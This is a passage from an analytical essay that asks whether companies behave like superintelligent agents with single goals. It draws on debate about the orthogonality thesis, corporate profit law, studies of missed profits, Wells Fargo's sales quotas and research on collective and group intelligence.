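Cannon also posted a summary of the paper on LessWrong and asked readers to find mistakes in it. An early commenter questioned the premise about control, saying that few people who worry about AI believe a superintelligence would *definitely* escape human control, only that it could. Müller and Cannon confirmed that they meant "definitely", but accepted that the argument might not need the word.

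Several readers denied that the orthogonality thesis limits what an agent can think about. An agent could understand every item on the list of moral thoughts, and even believe them, without being moved by them. One reader illustrated this with a story. Somebody has locked everyone you love in a secret prison and put you in a simulation full of unconscious characters. If White wins a certain game of Go, the real people go free, and if Black wins, they suffer forever. You would bribe Black to lose, stay alive at all costs and seize whatever power helped, and you would ignore a character who urged you to take up meditation. You would be as intelligent as before, but you would care about the game more than anything else in the simulation.

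The story is convincing because the person in it has an excellent reason to care about Go. It shows that someone with full human intelligence can be ruthlessly single-minded, but not that an intelligent agent would keep caring about Go for no reason. The two sides understood ethical reasoning differently. The reader who told the story held that such reasoning consists of weighing some desires against others and cannot create new ones. Müller and Cannon replied to another reader that they had no theory of how goals relate to each other, and that an agent might need some fixed goals to judge anything by.

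Another reader offered a counterexample, a version of Hutter's idealised agent AIXI that a computer could run in principle, though it would need more computing power than our universe allows. It would be superintelligent by any reasonable measure, and its goal would never change. The reply was that AIXI does not count because it cannot reason about its goals. But this comes close to conceding that a notion of intelligence can be general enough to be dangerous and still exclude ethical reflection, which Müller and Cannon had doubted, since AIXI appears to be intelligent in that sense. They can still maintain that any system people can build will be different.

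Reflection also doesn't have to lead everyone to the same conclusion. Müller and Cannon gave the example of an adult who sees that the point of playing chess with a small child is to enjoy it together, and lets the child win. A reader pointed out that another parent might reflect just as much, decide that children must learn how hard the world is, and play to win. An American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist could each become far more intelligent and keep their loyalties, since those loyalties came from history, not logic. When Müller and Cannon suggested that the results of reflecting on goals would at least not be random, someone replied that predictable results can still be terrible.

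This last objection is the most damaging because it holds even if Müller and Cannon are right about nearly everything. Even if a superintelligence examined its final goals and changed them for reasons it considered good, people would still need a reason to expect the new goals to include people's interests.

The standard argument also has a second gap, separate from the one Müller and Cannon describe. The claim that any level of intelligence *can* go with any goal implies only that a disaster is possible. To show that the risk is serious, one must also show that the AI systems people actually build have a fair chance of ending up with harmful goals. That depends on how developers train them, so a definition of intelligence cannot settle it.

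Müller and Cannon doubt that anything could be flexible enough to be dangerous and yet never question its goals. Companies might provide a test, since a company that entered new markets, rewrote its own procedures and lobbied for friendlier laws, all solely for profit, would be some evidence against their view. They could answer that a company consists of people who do question its goals and sometimes change them. The strength of this evidence depends on whether real companies pursue profit as single-mindedly as Chiang supposes.

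## Do companies pursue a single metric, and how well?

Chiang claims that companies want only profit and that they pursue it relentlessly. People who accept the first claim often cite the law, which they say requires directors to maximize profit.

### What the law requires

In 1916 the Ford Motor Company had a surplus of almost $112 million. It had paid $41 million in special dividends between 1911 and 1915, but Henry Ford, who controlled the company, announced that for now it would pay only the regular dividend of $1.2 million a year. He wanted to build a huge new plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, although the company could sell every car it made at the old price. He said his ambition was "to employ still more men" and help them build up their lives and homes. John and Horace Dodge, who were minority shareholders, sued.

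The most famous statement of a duty to make profits comes from *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), in which the Michigan Supreme Court said that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors may choose the means to that end but may not replace it with another. The judges upheld an order to pay a special dividend of more than $19 million. But they lifted a lower court's ban on Ford's new plant and left its price cut alone, though by their own figures the company was giving up at least $48 million in a year. They explained that "the judges are not business experts" and that a plan might pay off later.

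The judges were following what lawyers now call the business judgment rule. Courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company, and a shareholder who sues must rebut that presumption. All 50 states have adopted the rule in some form, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Business Reforms Show Shareholder Democracy Is Thriving* (2025), an opinion piece by supporters of a Texas law that wrote it into statute. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, a shareholder can rebut the presumption by proving gross negligence. Texas now requires proof of something worse, according to Mondaq's *Texas Enacts Business-Friendly Reforms in Bid to Dethrone Delaware's Corporate Dominance*. In either state, the rule protects a board that doubles wages because it expects fewer people to quit, even if profits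 fall.

Legal scholars disagree about how much of a duty remains. Lynn Stout wrote in *The myth of governing for shareholder value* that American law does not require companies to maximise their share price or their shareholders' wealth. Rhee (2023), in *The Neoliberal Corporate Purpose of Dodge v. Ford and Shareholder Primacy*, counted a century of citations and found that *Dodge* never had much influence on judges. Its fame grew after 1980, almost entirely in law reviews. But Stephen Bainbridge argues in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (2022), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that the passage about profit was essential to the ruling, because the court could not have ordered the dividend without first finding that Ford had put other people's benefit ahead of the shareholders'. He adds that Michigan judges cited *Dodge* with approval in 1931, 1934 and 2006, and that Delaware's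 courts are, if anything, stricter.

Delaware courts enforce the duty in some situations. In 2010 one ruled against the founders of the classified-advertising site craigslist, who had protected the company's culture in ways that harmed eBay, a shareholder. Kuipers also describes the *Revlon* decision of 1986, under which directors must get the highest price for shareholders once a sale of the company is inevitable. Otherwise, he concludes, directors may consider workers, customers or the climate as long as they can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interest. The two scholarly camps disagree less in practice than in theory, because even a judge who thinks that directors must aim at profit will rarely check how hard they tried. Law & Liberty's *The Future of Shareholder Wealth Maximization* insists that the duty is real, but describes it as a standard of conduct and not a rule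 requiring any particular financial result.

The law does narrow the goal in one respect. Meta shareholder James McRitchie argued that most investors hold shares across the whole economy, so Meta's directors fail them if the company profits by damaging other businesses. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed his suit, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, in 2024. Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta* summarises the ruling as saying that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company and need not protect their other investments. Meta's directors may therefore ignore a great deal of harm elsewhere, though no court will force them to make as much profit as possible.

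### Profit, "good enough" and the coalition

Economists usually assume that companies maximise profit whatever the law says. In the textbook model, a company keeps adjusting its prices and output until no change would earn it more. Suppose a café can sell 100 cups of coffee a day at $4 or 130 at $3.50, and each cup costs $1 to make. Its daily profit is $300 at the higher price and $325 at the lower one, so the textbook café charges $3.50, then tries $3.40 to see if that earns more.

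Rhee (2018) contrasts two remarks from the 1960s. Milton Friedman wrote that business has "only one social responsibility", to increase its profits. John Kenneth Galbraith wrote that economists and businesspeople had tacitly abandoned their commitment to maximising. Both could be right, because Friedman was saying what companies should do, while Galbraith was describing what they did.

The American social scientist Herbert Simon doubted that anyone could do what the textbook describes, because a manager has no list of the profit at every possible price, and finding out takes time. He argued in the 1950s that people instead "satisfice", meaning they search until they reach a level they have set as good enough. A café owner who hopes for $280 a day never discovers that a price of $3.50 is better, because $4 already meets her target. If she falls short, she searches again, and if she keeps falling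 short, she lowers the target. One can reply that stopping early is the best policy when searching takes a lot of time or money, but she could know that only if she knew roughly what further searching would find, and she doesn't.

Richard Cyert and James March extended this idea to whole companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things. They said a typical business has five goals, for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit, each with its own "good enough" level. These goals can conflict. The sales department wants full warehouses so that no customer has to wait, while the finance department wants empty ones because stock ties up money. Cyert and March thought companies seldom resolve such conflicts and instead attend to one goal at a time, usually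 one they are currently failing to meet. In good years, companies use spare money to keep everyone content.

They tested the theory in a department store. A buyer there set ordinary prices by dividing the cost of an item by 0.6 and moving the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. A simple program built on rules like this one predicted 188 of 197 prices to the penny. It required no information about demand and no assumption that the store wanted to maximise anything. An observer could therefore have predicted the store's prices better by learning its habits than by working out the most profitable prices. The store may still have cared about profit, since such rules may have grown out of long experience of what makes money.

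Managers' own interests move the company further from the textbook model. In a large company, thousands of shareholders own the business but a few executives run it, and their interests may differ. A chief executive may prefer a bigger company because bigger companies pay their executives more, and a plant manager may put off closing a plant because doing so would be miserable. No single shareholder gains enough from watching the managers to make the effort worthwhile. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, where the owner is the principal and the manager is the agent, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf.

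One check on managers is the hostile takeover, in which a buyer purchases the company from its shareholders without the managers' consent and usually replaces the managers. Starting in the 1980s, American states passed laws at different times that made such takeovers harder. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used the differences in timing in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003) to compare companies that had gained protection with companies that had not. In the protected companies, wages rose, managers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell. Many of these managers apparently wanted to avoid trouble more than to expand their companies or raise the share price.

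Müller and Cannon doubt that a system could be dangerous without questioning its goals. Companies are a poor test of this because most large ones have several goals, which their members keep renegotiating.

### Measuring the profits that companies miss

A company could have mixed motives and still be very good at making money. To find out how good, economists look for cases where they can compare what a company earned with what it could have earned.

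Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow compared actual prices with the most profitable ones for 73 American chains of food shops, drugstores and general retailers in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (2019). Checkout records showed that most chains charge nearly the same price for a product in every branch, whether the neighbourhood is rich or poor, even though customers in different branches react differently to prices. If a 1% price rise loses a shop 3% of its sales, the most profitable price in the standard model is one and a half times the cost of the item. If it loses only 2%, the best price is twice the cost. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated these reactions for each branch and calculated that the median chain gives up about $16 million of profit a year by not adjusting its prices to them. When asked why, people in the industry often mentioned managers' inertia and worries about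 the brand. The chains were better at setting their overall price levels, since differences in average prices between chains roughly matched the model.

A price that looks more profitable to an outsider may not be, because rivals respond. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) reports on research at Columbia Business School that used 11 million records of digital camera sales in 1,600 local markets to simulate what three chains would earn under national and local prices. In the simulation, two electronics chains that faced competitors nearly everywhere earned more with a single national price, which kept them out of local price wars. A discount chain with fewer nearby rivals earned more by setting prices locally.

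In *More than a Penny's Worth* (2023), Avner Strulov-Shlain measured a smaller error that competitors' reactions are less likely to explain. Shoppers treat a rise from $4.99 to $5.00 as if it were more than 20 cents. Retailers know that prices ending in 99 cents work and use them constantly, but across 3,500 products at 25 chains they priced as if the effect were much weaker than it is. He estimated that they lose between 1% and 4% of their potential gross profit. Rules of thumb explained their prices better than optimisation did, so retailers still seem to use some of the habits that Cyert and March found among department store buyers sixty years earlier.

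*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Ali Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2024) uses internal data from a large American airline. The airline's pricing software was sophisticated, but it relied on inputs from separate departments, and those inputs were biased. In simulations, correcting one department's bias at a time made little difference, and revenue rose only when the departments' decisions were coordinated. This is what one would expect if the airline is a coalition in which each department has adapted to the others' mistakes.

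These studies rely on models of what would have happened otherwise, but Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, ran an experiment. They randomly assigned some plants owned by large textile firms near Mumbai to receive months of free help from a consulting company. The consultants recommended elementary practices: recording defects and looking for their causes, maintaining machines before they break, and keeping track of the yarn in the storeroom. A comparison group got only a brief diagnosis. In the first year, productivity in the plants that received help rose by 17% relative to the comparison group. The help would have cost about $250,000 per firm at market rates. PEDL (2017), a research programme on business in poorer countries, puts the typical first-year gain in profit at $325,000.

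The owners wanted the extra money, but Bloom and colleagues concluded that they mostly did not know about the practices or did not believe they would help. When members of the team returned about nine years later, the plants had dropped around half of the practices they had adopted, often after a manager left or because the directors were too busy. They were still clearly better run than the comparison plants. The study covered fewer than 30 plants, all owned by family firms in one industry, so we can infer little about Apple or Toyota from the size of the gain.

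Sometimes the missing knowledge is already inside the company. *The UFAI among us* describes companies as good at passing information down a hierarchy and poor at passing it up. One remedy is an internal prediction market, in which employees trade contracts that pay out if, say, a product launches on time, and the price serves as a forecast. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013; journal version 2015) studied such markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. At Ford, staff bet on the weekly sales of six vehicle models, with a few $100 gift certificates as prizes. The average squared error of their forecasts was 25% lower than that of the company's own experts. There were few forecasts to compare, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The markets at Google and Koch also beat the experts' estimates, although those experts may have put less work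 into their estimates than Ford's did.

Traders in Google's markets were too optimistic about outcomes that would be good for the company, especially when they or their friends worked on the project, though the bias faded as they gained experience. But they also made unfavorable forecasts. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and traders had given the search very low odds of success. "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company," a senior manager joked at a staff meeting. The manager then announced that the plan had changed, and Google made the hire that quarter.

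The companies nevertheless discontinued these markets, and Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes a mixed record at Google and many other companies. Perhaps the forecasts were not worth the effort. A manager might also not want a public price on the chance that her project will be late.

### Can outsiders name a better strategy?

Yudkowsky uses observations of this kind to argue that companies are not superintelligences. A superintelligence would be instrumentally efficient, so nobody could name a better way for it to reach its goal. On Arbital he imagines someone who says that a company could do 10% better by acting differently, measured by the value of its future cash flows or any other reasonable account of its goal. We would not dismiss this claim out of hand, although we would dismiss a claim to have a simple way of predicting 10% moves in share prices.

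Investors can profit from correcting a wrong share price, because they can buy a share they know is too cheap until it no longer is. But when they know that a company has a bad strategy, they usually can't correct it unless they buy enough of the company to change its management. Yudkowsky notes that share prices often jump when a company fires its chief executive or gives up a mistake that many investors had recognised for years. He also notes that most companies do not even use internal prediction markets.

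The studies support his conclusion to varying degrees. In the Indian trial, outsiders named a better strategy, the firms tried it, and it worked. The retail studies show that even large, experienced companies err consistently in one direction, which an efficient agent would not do. But the errors Strulov-Shlain found cost a few percent of profit, not 10%, and he needed a huge amount of data to find them. An ordinary shopper who thinks she could run the supermarket better is probably wrong. Big strategic mistakes may cost far more than badly chosen prices, but they are harder to study because nobody can rerun a merger. No human passes this test of efficiency either, so failing it does not make a company stupid.

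Economists usually reply that competition will drive badly run firms out of the market, a view that NBER's *Does Management Matter?* describes. On this view, companies need not understand their mistakes, because those that happen to be well run will survive.

Competition had not driven badly run firms out of the Indian textile industry. Bloom and colleagues think this was because a better-run firm could grow only as fast as its owners could find time to supervise new plants, so the worst firms kept their customers. Within three years, the firms that received advice had opened more plants, which suggests that competition was favoring better-run firms, but slowly. Much bad management also survives in rich countries. Chad Syverson, in *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), reports that within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top typically makes almost twice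 as much as one near the bottom from the same inputs. A US Census Bureau survey of more than 30,000 plants found that about 40% of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same company, where competition cannot directly weed out the worse-run plants.

Competition also rewards a company for beating its rivals, even if its strategy isn't the best possible. If every supermarket chain in a region charges uniform prices, none of them loses customers to a chain with a better strategy. The reply therefore gives good reason to expect companies that survive for decades to be competent at making money, but little reason to think that nobody could improve on what they do.

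### Goodhart's law at Wells Fargo

Companies rarely tell their staff to raise profit, because an employee such as a bank clerk cannot see how her work affects it. Instead, they give her a metric that has tended to correlate with profit in the past. But a statistical regularity like this tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something, as the British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. Goodhart's law is now better known in a later wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

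The American bank Wells Fargo is a well-documented example. Its executives tracked how many products, such as current accounts and credit cards, each household held. This was sensible, because people who trusted the bank tended to bring it more business, and those with several accounts seldom left. The executives set a goal of eight products per household, gave branch staff sales quotas, paid bonuses to those who met them and threatened the jobs of those who didn't.

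Some customers did not want eight products, so employees opened accounts without asking them. They moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look active, and invented email addresses to enrol people in online banking. In 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, reported that staff might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for 565,000 credit cards without permission. The bank had fired around 5,300 people over the practice but had kept the quotas. As a result, the number of products per customer, once a sign of customers' trust in the bank, partly reflected employees' fear.

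The bank harmed customers in pursuit of a number, as critics of companies would predict, but that number was not profit. The bank set aside about $2.6 million to refund the fees it had charged on the suspect accounts, and in 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations into its sales practices. An agent that cared only about profit and pursued it well would have stopped the fraud years earlier. The clerks were protecting their jobs, their managers were protecting the figures they reported to their superiors, and senior executives were telling investors how many products each household had.

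## Are companies more intelligent than the people in them?

A company can overlook easy profits and still solve problems that none of its employees could solve alone. No single engineer could design a modern airliner, but Boeing and Airbus have each designed several. Whether this makes a company more intelligent than its engineers depends partly on the kind of advantage one means. Nick Bostrom described three kinds in *Superintelligence* (2014).

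A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter, a collective superintelligence is especially good at work that its members can divide up and do at the same time. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than we are. Bostrom compares this to the difference between humans and other animals, since a chimpanzee would not learn algebra even with more time.

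Companies come closest to Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence, which EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes as a system whose performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Today's companies are themselves current cognitive systems, so none can meet this standard. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, calls companies strong examples of collective intelligence but superintelligent "only in a limited sense". It is more informative to ask at which tasks a company outperforms its best member, and by how much.

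### Speed

In a video from the end of 2018, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, considers whether companies are more intelligent than the people in them. He distinguishes two kinds of speed: throughput, the amount of work a system finishes in a given time, and latency, the time it takes to deal with one thing. Mailing someone a disk full of data has much higher throughput than a slow dial-up connection, but it also has higher latency, because the first file takes days to arrive.

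Companies resemble the disk in the post. If a company has to add up a thousand numbers, ten employees can take a hundred each and finish much sooner than one. But if it has to simulate a process by hand, and each step depends on the result of the one before, hiring more people does not speed up the work, because the person assigned to step 500 has to wait for step 499.

Most projects mix both kinds of work. Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, and 10 of those days are spent on steps that must be done in order. If 90 people share the other 90 days of work, the project takes 11 days. With a million people, it still takes 10. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and human teams usually do worse than it predicts because their members have to keep each other informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950.

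Arbital concludes that companies have no basic speed advantage over the people in them, because "speed does not parallelize". No number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute.

A company usually reacts more slowly than a person would. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a branch of Target, an American retail chain. An employee can try to stop the thief at once, but that reaction uses only one person's thinking. Target may have been much cleverer than any individual in deciding where to put staff and what to tell them to do, but it made those decisions over months or years. Miles believes this slowness is a large part of what keeps companies controllable, since even governments sometimes move fast enough to deal with them.

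### Dividing the work

A company gains most from specialisation. To build a rocket, it can hire different experts in engines, aerodynamics, structures and electronics, and no one person could be as good at all of these. Miles thinks this gives a company superhumanly broad intelligence but not superhumanly high intelligence, because in each speciality it is only about as good as the best specialist it employs.

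Arbital rates the result more highly, describing companies as "strongly superhuman" at tasks that many people can work on in parallel. It expects Boeing's best possible airliner to be far superior to anything one Boeing engineer could design. Miles and Arbital can both be right, because no individual could design the finished aircraft alone, even though someone on the staff was capable of each piece of reasoning that went into it.

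Some of this advantage is simply labour. If 5,000 engineers work on an aircraft for six years, they put in 30,000 years of work, while one engineer puts in six. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence doesn't adjust for this difference, because it is based only on how well an agent does. Yudkowsky compares how well agents do with the same resources, and by that standard the company's advantage is much smaller. It would still have some, because a person who lived for 30,000 years would probably forget most of what they had learnt about one part of the aircraft before they started on the next.

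Companies also get abilities from their employees that don't depend on dividing up work. Besides general intelligence, Arbital lists a grasp of the wider strategic situation and enough understanding of human psychology to deceive people. Because these abilities are human, other people can usually understand what a company is doing. A rival's managers may not foresee a price war, but once it starts, they can see why it might work.

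### The best of many ideas

A company can ask everyone for an idea and use the best one, even though it can't divide up the task of having a good idea the way engineers divide up the design of an aircraft. Miles built a simple model to see how much this helps. Each person suggests one idea, and the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution (bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120.

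The expected quality of the best idea is 100 + 20 × m. Here m is the number of standard deviations by which the highest of several random draws exceeds the mean, on average. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. The first column of results below follows from this. (The lower figures that Miles gives aloud, such as 107 for two people and about 135 for a thousand, do not fit a standard deviation of 20.)

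| Number of people | Independent ideas, perfect choice | Ideas correlated 0.5, perfect choice | Independent ideas, judgement correlated 0.5 with quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 106 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 115 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 132 |

Even if everyone's ideas are independent and the best one is always chosen, the gains shrink quickly. The first hundred people raise the expected result by 50 points, and the next nine hundred add only 15. Miles wondered what would happen with all seven billion people then alive. The expected result would be about 228. The 165 expected from a thousand people is still impressive by human standards, since one person working alone would have an idea that good only about once in 1,700 attempts.

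Miles points out that real companies do worse than his model, partly because the people in a company have often had similar training, read the same reports and made the same mistakes, so their ideas resemble each other. If the quality of their ideas has a correlation of 0.5, half of the variation in quality is common to everyone, and a company cannot escape a shared misconception by choosing among people who all have it. The other half differs from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the quality of the best of a hundred ideas falls to about 135.

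The second reason is that somebody has to recognise the best idea. If the chooser's impression of an idea correlates only 0.5 with its real quality, then on average half of the chosen idea's apparent advantage is illusory, and the idea picked from a hundred scores about 125 instead of 150. If both problems occur, and the chooser judges the remaining differences equally badly, the score is about 118. Three independent people who always knew which of their ideas was best would do almost as well.

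AISafety.info makes a similar point, suggesting that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, because Einstein was thinking on a "qualitatively higher level". In Miles's model, the best idea of ten thousand ordinary people scores about 177, so a single thinker whose typical idea scored 180 would beat them. This comparison illustrates the claim but does not support it, since nobody knows where Einstein belongs on such a scale.

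Extra people add so little in a normal distribution because very high scores are extremely rare. They help much more if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, as may be true of new drugs or new businesses. In some such distributions, the value of the best idea grows with the square root of the number of ideas, so a hundred times as many people would produce a best idea worth ten times as much.

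### What happens in brainstorming meetings

Companies often collect ideas by putting people in a room together. In a 1958 experiment at Yale, people who worked alone and then pooled their ideas produced about twice as many as groups of the same size who worked together. Later experiments have repeatedly found that people produce fewer ideas when they work in groups.

*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) reports four experiments on why people produce fewer ideas in a group than the same number of people working alone. People in a group might leave the work to others, fear looking foolish, or lose ideas while they wait for someone else to stop talking. Psychologists call the last of these production blocking, and it happens because only one person in a group can talk at a time, whereas people working alone can all produce ideas at once. Telling people that the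 researchers would assess them individually made them more productive, but those in groups still did much worse than those working alone. In the last experiment, Diehl and Stroebe controlled when people could speak, and found that blocking accounted for most of the loss.

Having more ideas does not help a company much if they are all mediocre, so Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich looked at the quality of the best ones. URENIO's *Evaluation of different approaches to brainstorming* (2010) summarises their experiment with students. Some groups worked together throughout, while in others the members worked alone first and then met. The groups whose members started alone produced about three times as many ideas in the same time, and both their average idea and their best idea were better. Groups that worked together throughout built on each other's suggestions more often, but this did not make the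 ideas better.

Both kinds of group were poor at judging which of their ideas were good. That matters for Miles's model, in which bad judgement does more harm than shared misconceptions. Real companies have an extra difficulty because their staff are not equals. "The boss is always right," Terwiesch said of typical brainstorming meetings, in Knowledge at Wharton's *How group dynamics may be killing innovation*.

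### Ideas that nobody in charge can recognise

In 2016 AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that a professional commentating on the match thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be crucial to AlphaGo's victory. Miles argues that a company of human players would never have made this move, because even if one of them had suggested it, the people in charge would almost certainly have rejected it. A company's strategic intelligence is therefore limited by its decision-makers' ability to recognize a good idea.

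This ceiling is lower for some problems than for others. Checking an idea is often much easier than thinking of it. Anyone can tell that a rocket has exploded, although spotting the fault in the blueprints takes nearly as much skill as designing a rocket that works. Companies can also get around the limits of their managers' judgement by running experiments. A drug company can test thousands of molecules and give the most promising to patients, so it does not need anybody who can tell by looking at a molecule that it will lower blood pressure. A supermarket can try two layouts in different branches and keep the one that sells more.

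Experiments are least useful for a company's most important decisions. A board considering a merger cannot try it in one town first, and by the time the results are in, so much else has changed that the directors may still disagree about whether it was a good idea. Miles's argument is strongest for decisions like this, which a company makes rarely, cannot undo and has to judge in advance.

### Kasparov versus the World

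In 1999 Microsoft hosted an online chess game between Kasparov, then world champion, and anyone who wanted to play. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had a day to vote on each move, could compare analyses on a forum, and received recommendations from four young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

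Miles and Arbital both cite the result as evidence that groups cannot combine their members' strategic ability into something much greater. But it is only one game, and the opponent was perhaps the best player in history. The crowd played far better than its average member could have, largely because tens of thousands of people let one strong player sort through their ideas. Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old American who was one of the advisers, gathered the best analysis from the forum, and for most of the game the voters chose the moves she recommended.

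Arbital applies the same reasoning to an imaginary company the size of Microsoft that had to play Go in 2010. It could pick its strongest player and perhaps improve a little on that person's play, but it would not beat the world champion. Miles's example was StarCraft, a video game of battles between armies, which he chose because humans could still beat AI at it at the time. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional players, each by five games to none, and by October it ranked above 99.8% of active human players. His point about companies still holds. A company that needed to win at StarCraft would hire an excellent player, because several fairly good players sharing control of one army would lose to that player.

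Groups do better when they are estimating something, as Ford's employees did when they bet on car sales. Some people guess too high and others too low, so combining their guesses cancels part of the error. Strategies rarely combine so well. If one general wants to attack from the north and another from the south, sending half the army each way may be worse than either plan.

Arbital says a large company's strategy is more like Go than aircraft design. It therefore expects companies to be "strategically dumber than their smartest employee", and often dumber than their chief executives. The argument is plausible, but Arbital offers no measurements to support it, and they would be hard to get. The smartest employee may have a better plan for the part of the business she knows, but not know that the bank has refused the loan the plan depends on.

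### Is there a general intelligence of groups?

Each of these comparisons covers one type of task, whereas psychologists measure human intelligence across many. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A statistical technique called factor analysis can summarise this tendency in a single factor, which typically accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks including solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and one factor accounted for 43% of the variation. That factor also predicted how well each group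 then played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A second study of 152 groups of two to five people gave a similar factor.

The members' own intelligence seemed to matter little, and this finding drew the most attention. Across both studies, the factor's correlation was only 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members and 0.19 with that of its most intelligent member. It was more closely related to how well members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), and it was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking. If this is right, one could assemble an intelligent group from ordinary people, and a company's intelligence might be a property of the company rather than of its members.

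Other researchers soon disputed the finding. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) tested 312 people in three studies and found that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. Neither emotional sensitivity nor equal turns at talking had a significant effect. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed data from six earlier samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that part of the pattern was an artefact of low effort, since a group that doesn't try will do badly on every task and appear to lack general ability. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this explanation.

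The largest analysis supporting the factor is *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), by Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley. It combines 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again finds a general factor. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that how the members worked together predicted a group's score about twice as well as their individual skill did.

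The 22 studies covered many groups, but Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that they all came from the same research team. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed the attempts to reproduce the factor and found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators had succeeded, while every independent one had failed at least in part. In the same paper's meta-analysis, the factor predicted performance on later tasks with a correlation of 0.26, half the figure for draughts in the original study. Most of the studies reviewed were too small to detect such relationships reliably.

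Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Graf-Drasch and colleagues reviewed 21 experiments and found a single factor for well-structured tasks, which have one correct answer, but several factors for open-ended tasks such as planning or resolving a conflict. Newer studies also disagree about the structure. In 2024 Rowe and colleagues tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley returned to the 22 studies in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025) and now divide the general factor into collective memory, attention and reasoning.

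Some groups seem to work well together on a range of tasks, but independent researchers have not shown that this is a single ability, separate from the intelligence of the members. Even a perfect measure of such an ability would not show that groups are more intelligent than people, because it would rank groups against other groups, much as an IQ test ranks people against other people. The groups in these studies had at most six members, who usually spent a few hours together, so the results are weak evidence about a company with 50,000 employees, departments and a history.

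### Are two heads better than one?

Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, tested 210 Australian students alone and in 105 pairs. Most partners had never met. On all five tests, the pairs did better than their members had done on average when working alone. On seven trick questions, where the obvious answer is usually wrong, the score rose from 48% alone to 70% in pairs.

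Part of that gain may come from seeing the questions a second time, since the students had just answered the same seven alone. A test of abstract patterns gives cleaner evidence, because the patterns students saw in pairs were different from the ones they saw alone but equally difficult. The score on that test rose from 69% to 80%. But Blanchard and colleagues compared each pair with the *average* of its two members. Scores varied enough between students that a pair could have gained about as much by letting its better member answer everything.

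The pairs' results depended heavily on individual intelligence, with a correlation of 0.65, far higher than in Woolley's groups. Working together improved results especially strongly in about a third of the pairs. Conversation in these pairs was more lopsided than in the weakest ones, and Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the more knowledgeable partner may have taken the lead. Woolley and colleagues found the opposite in larger groups, though the pattern fits the way the World followed Krush. When a question has a right answer, letting the person who knows it do the talking probably helps, provided the others can tell who that is.

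### Can a company make itself more intelligent?

Woolley and colleagues suggested in 2010 that a group's intelligence should be much easier to raise than a person's, for example by giving the group better tools for working together. A company can replace members, rearrange departments and change who reports to whom, while a person can't make such changes to the parts of their brain.

Arbital is sceptical because almost all of a company's thinking takes place in its employees' heads, which the company cannot redesign. It can only change the rules people work under, and attempts to do so often create bureaucracy that slows everyone down. This is too pessimistic about organisation, since better routines made the textile firms near Mumbai more productive. But nothing suggests that the first improvements there made the next ones easier to find.

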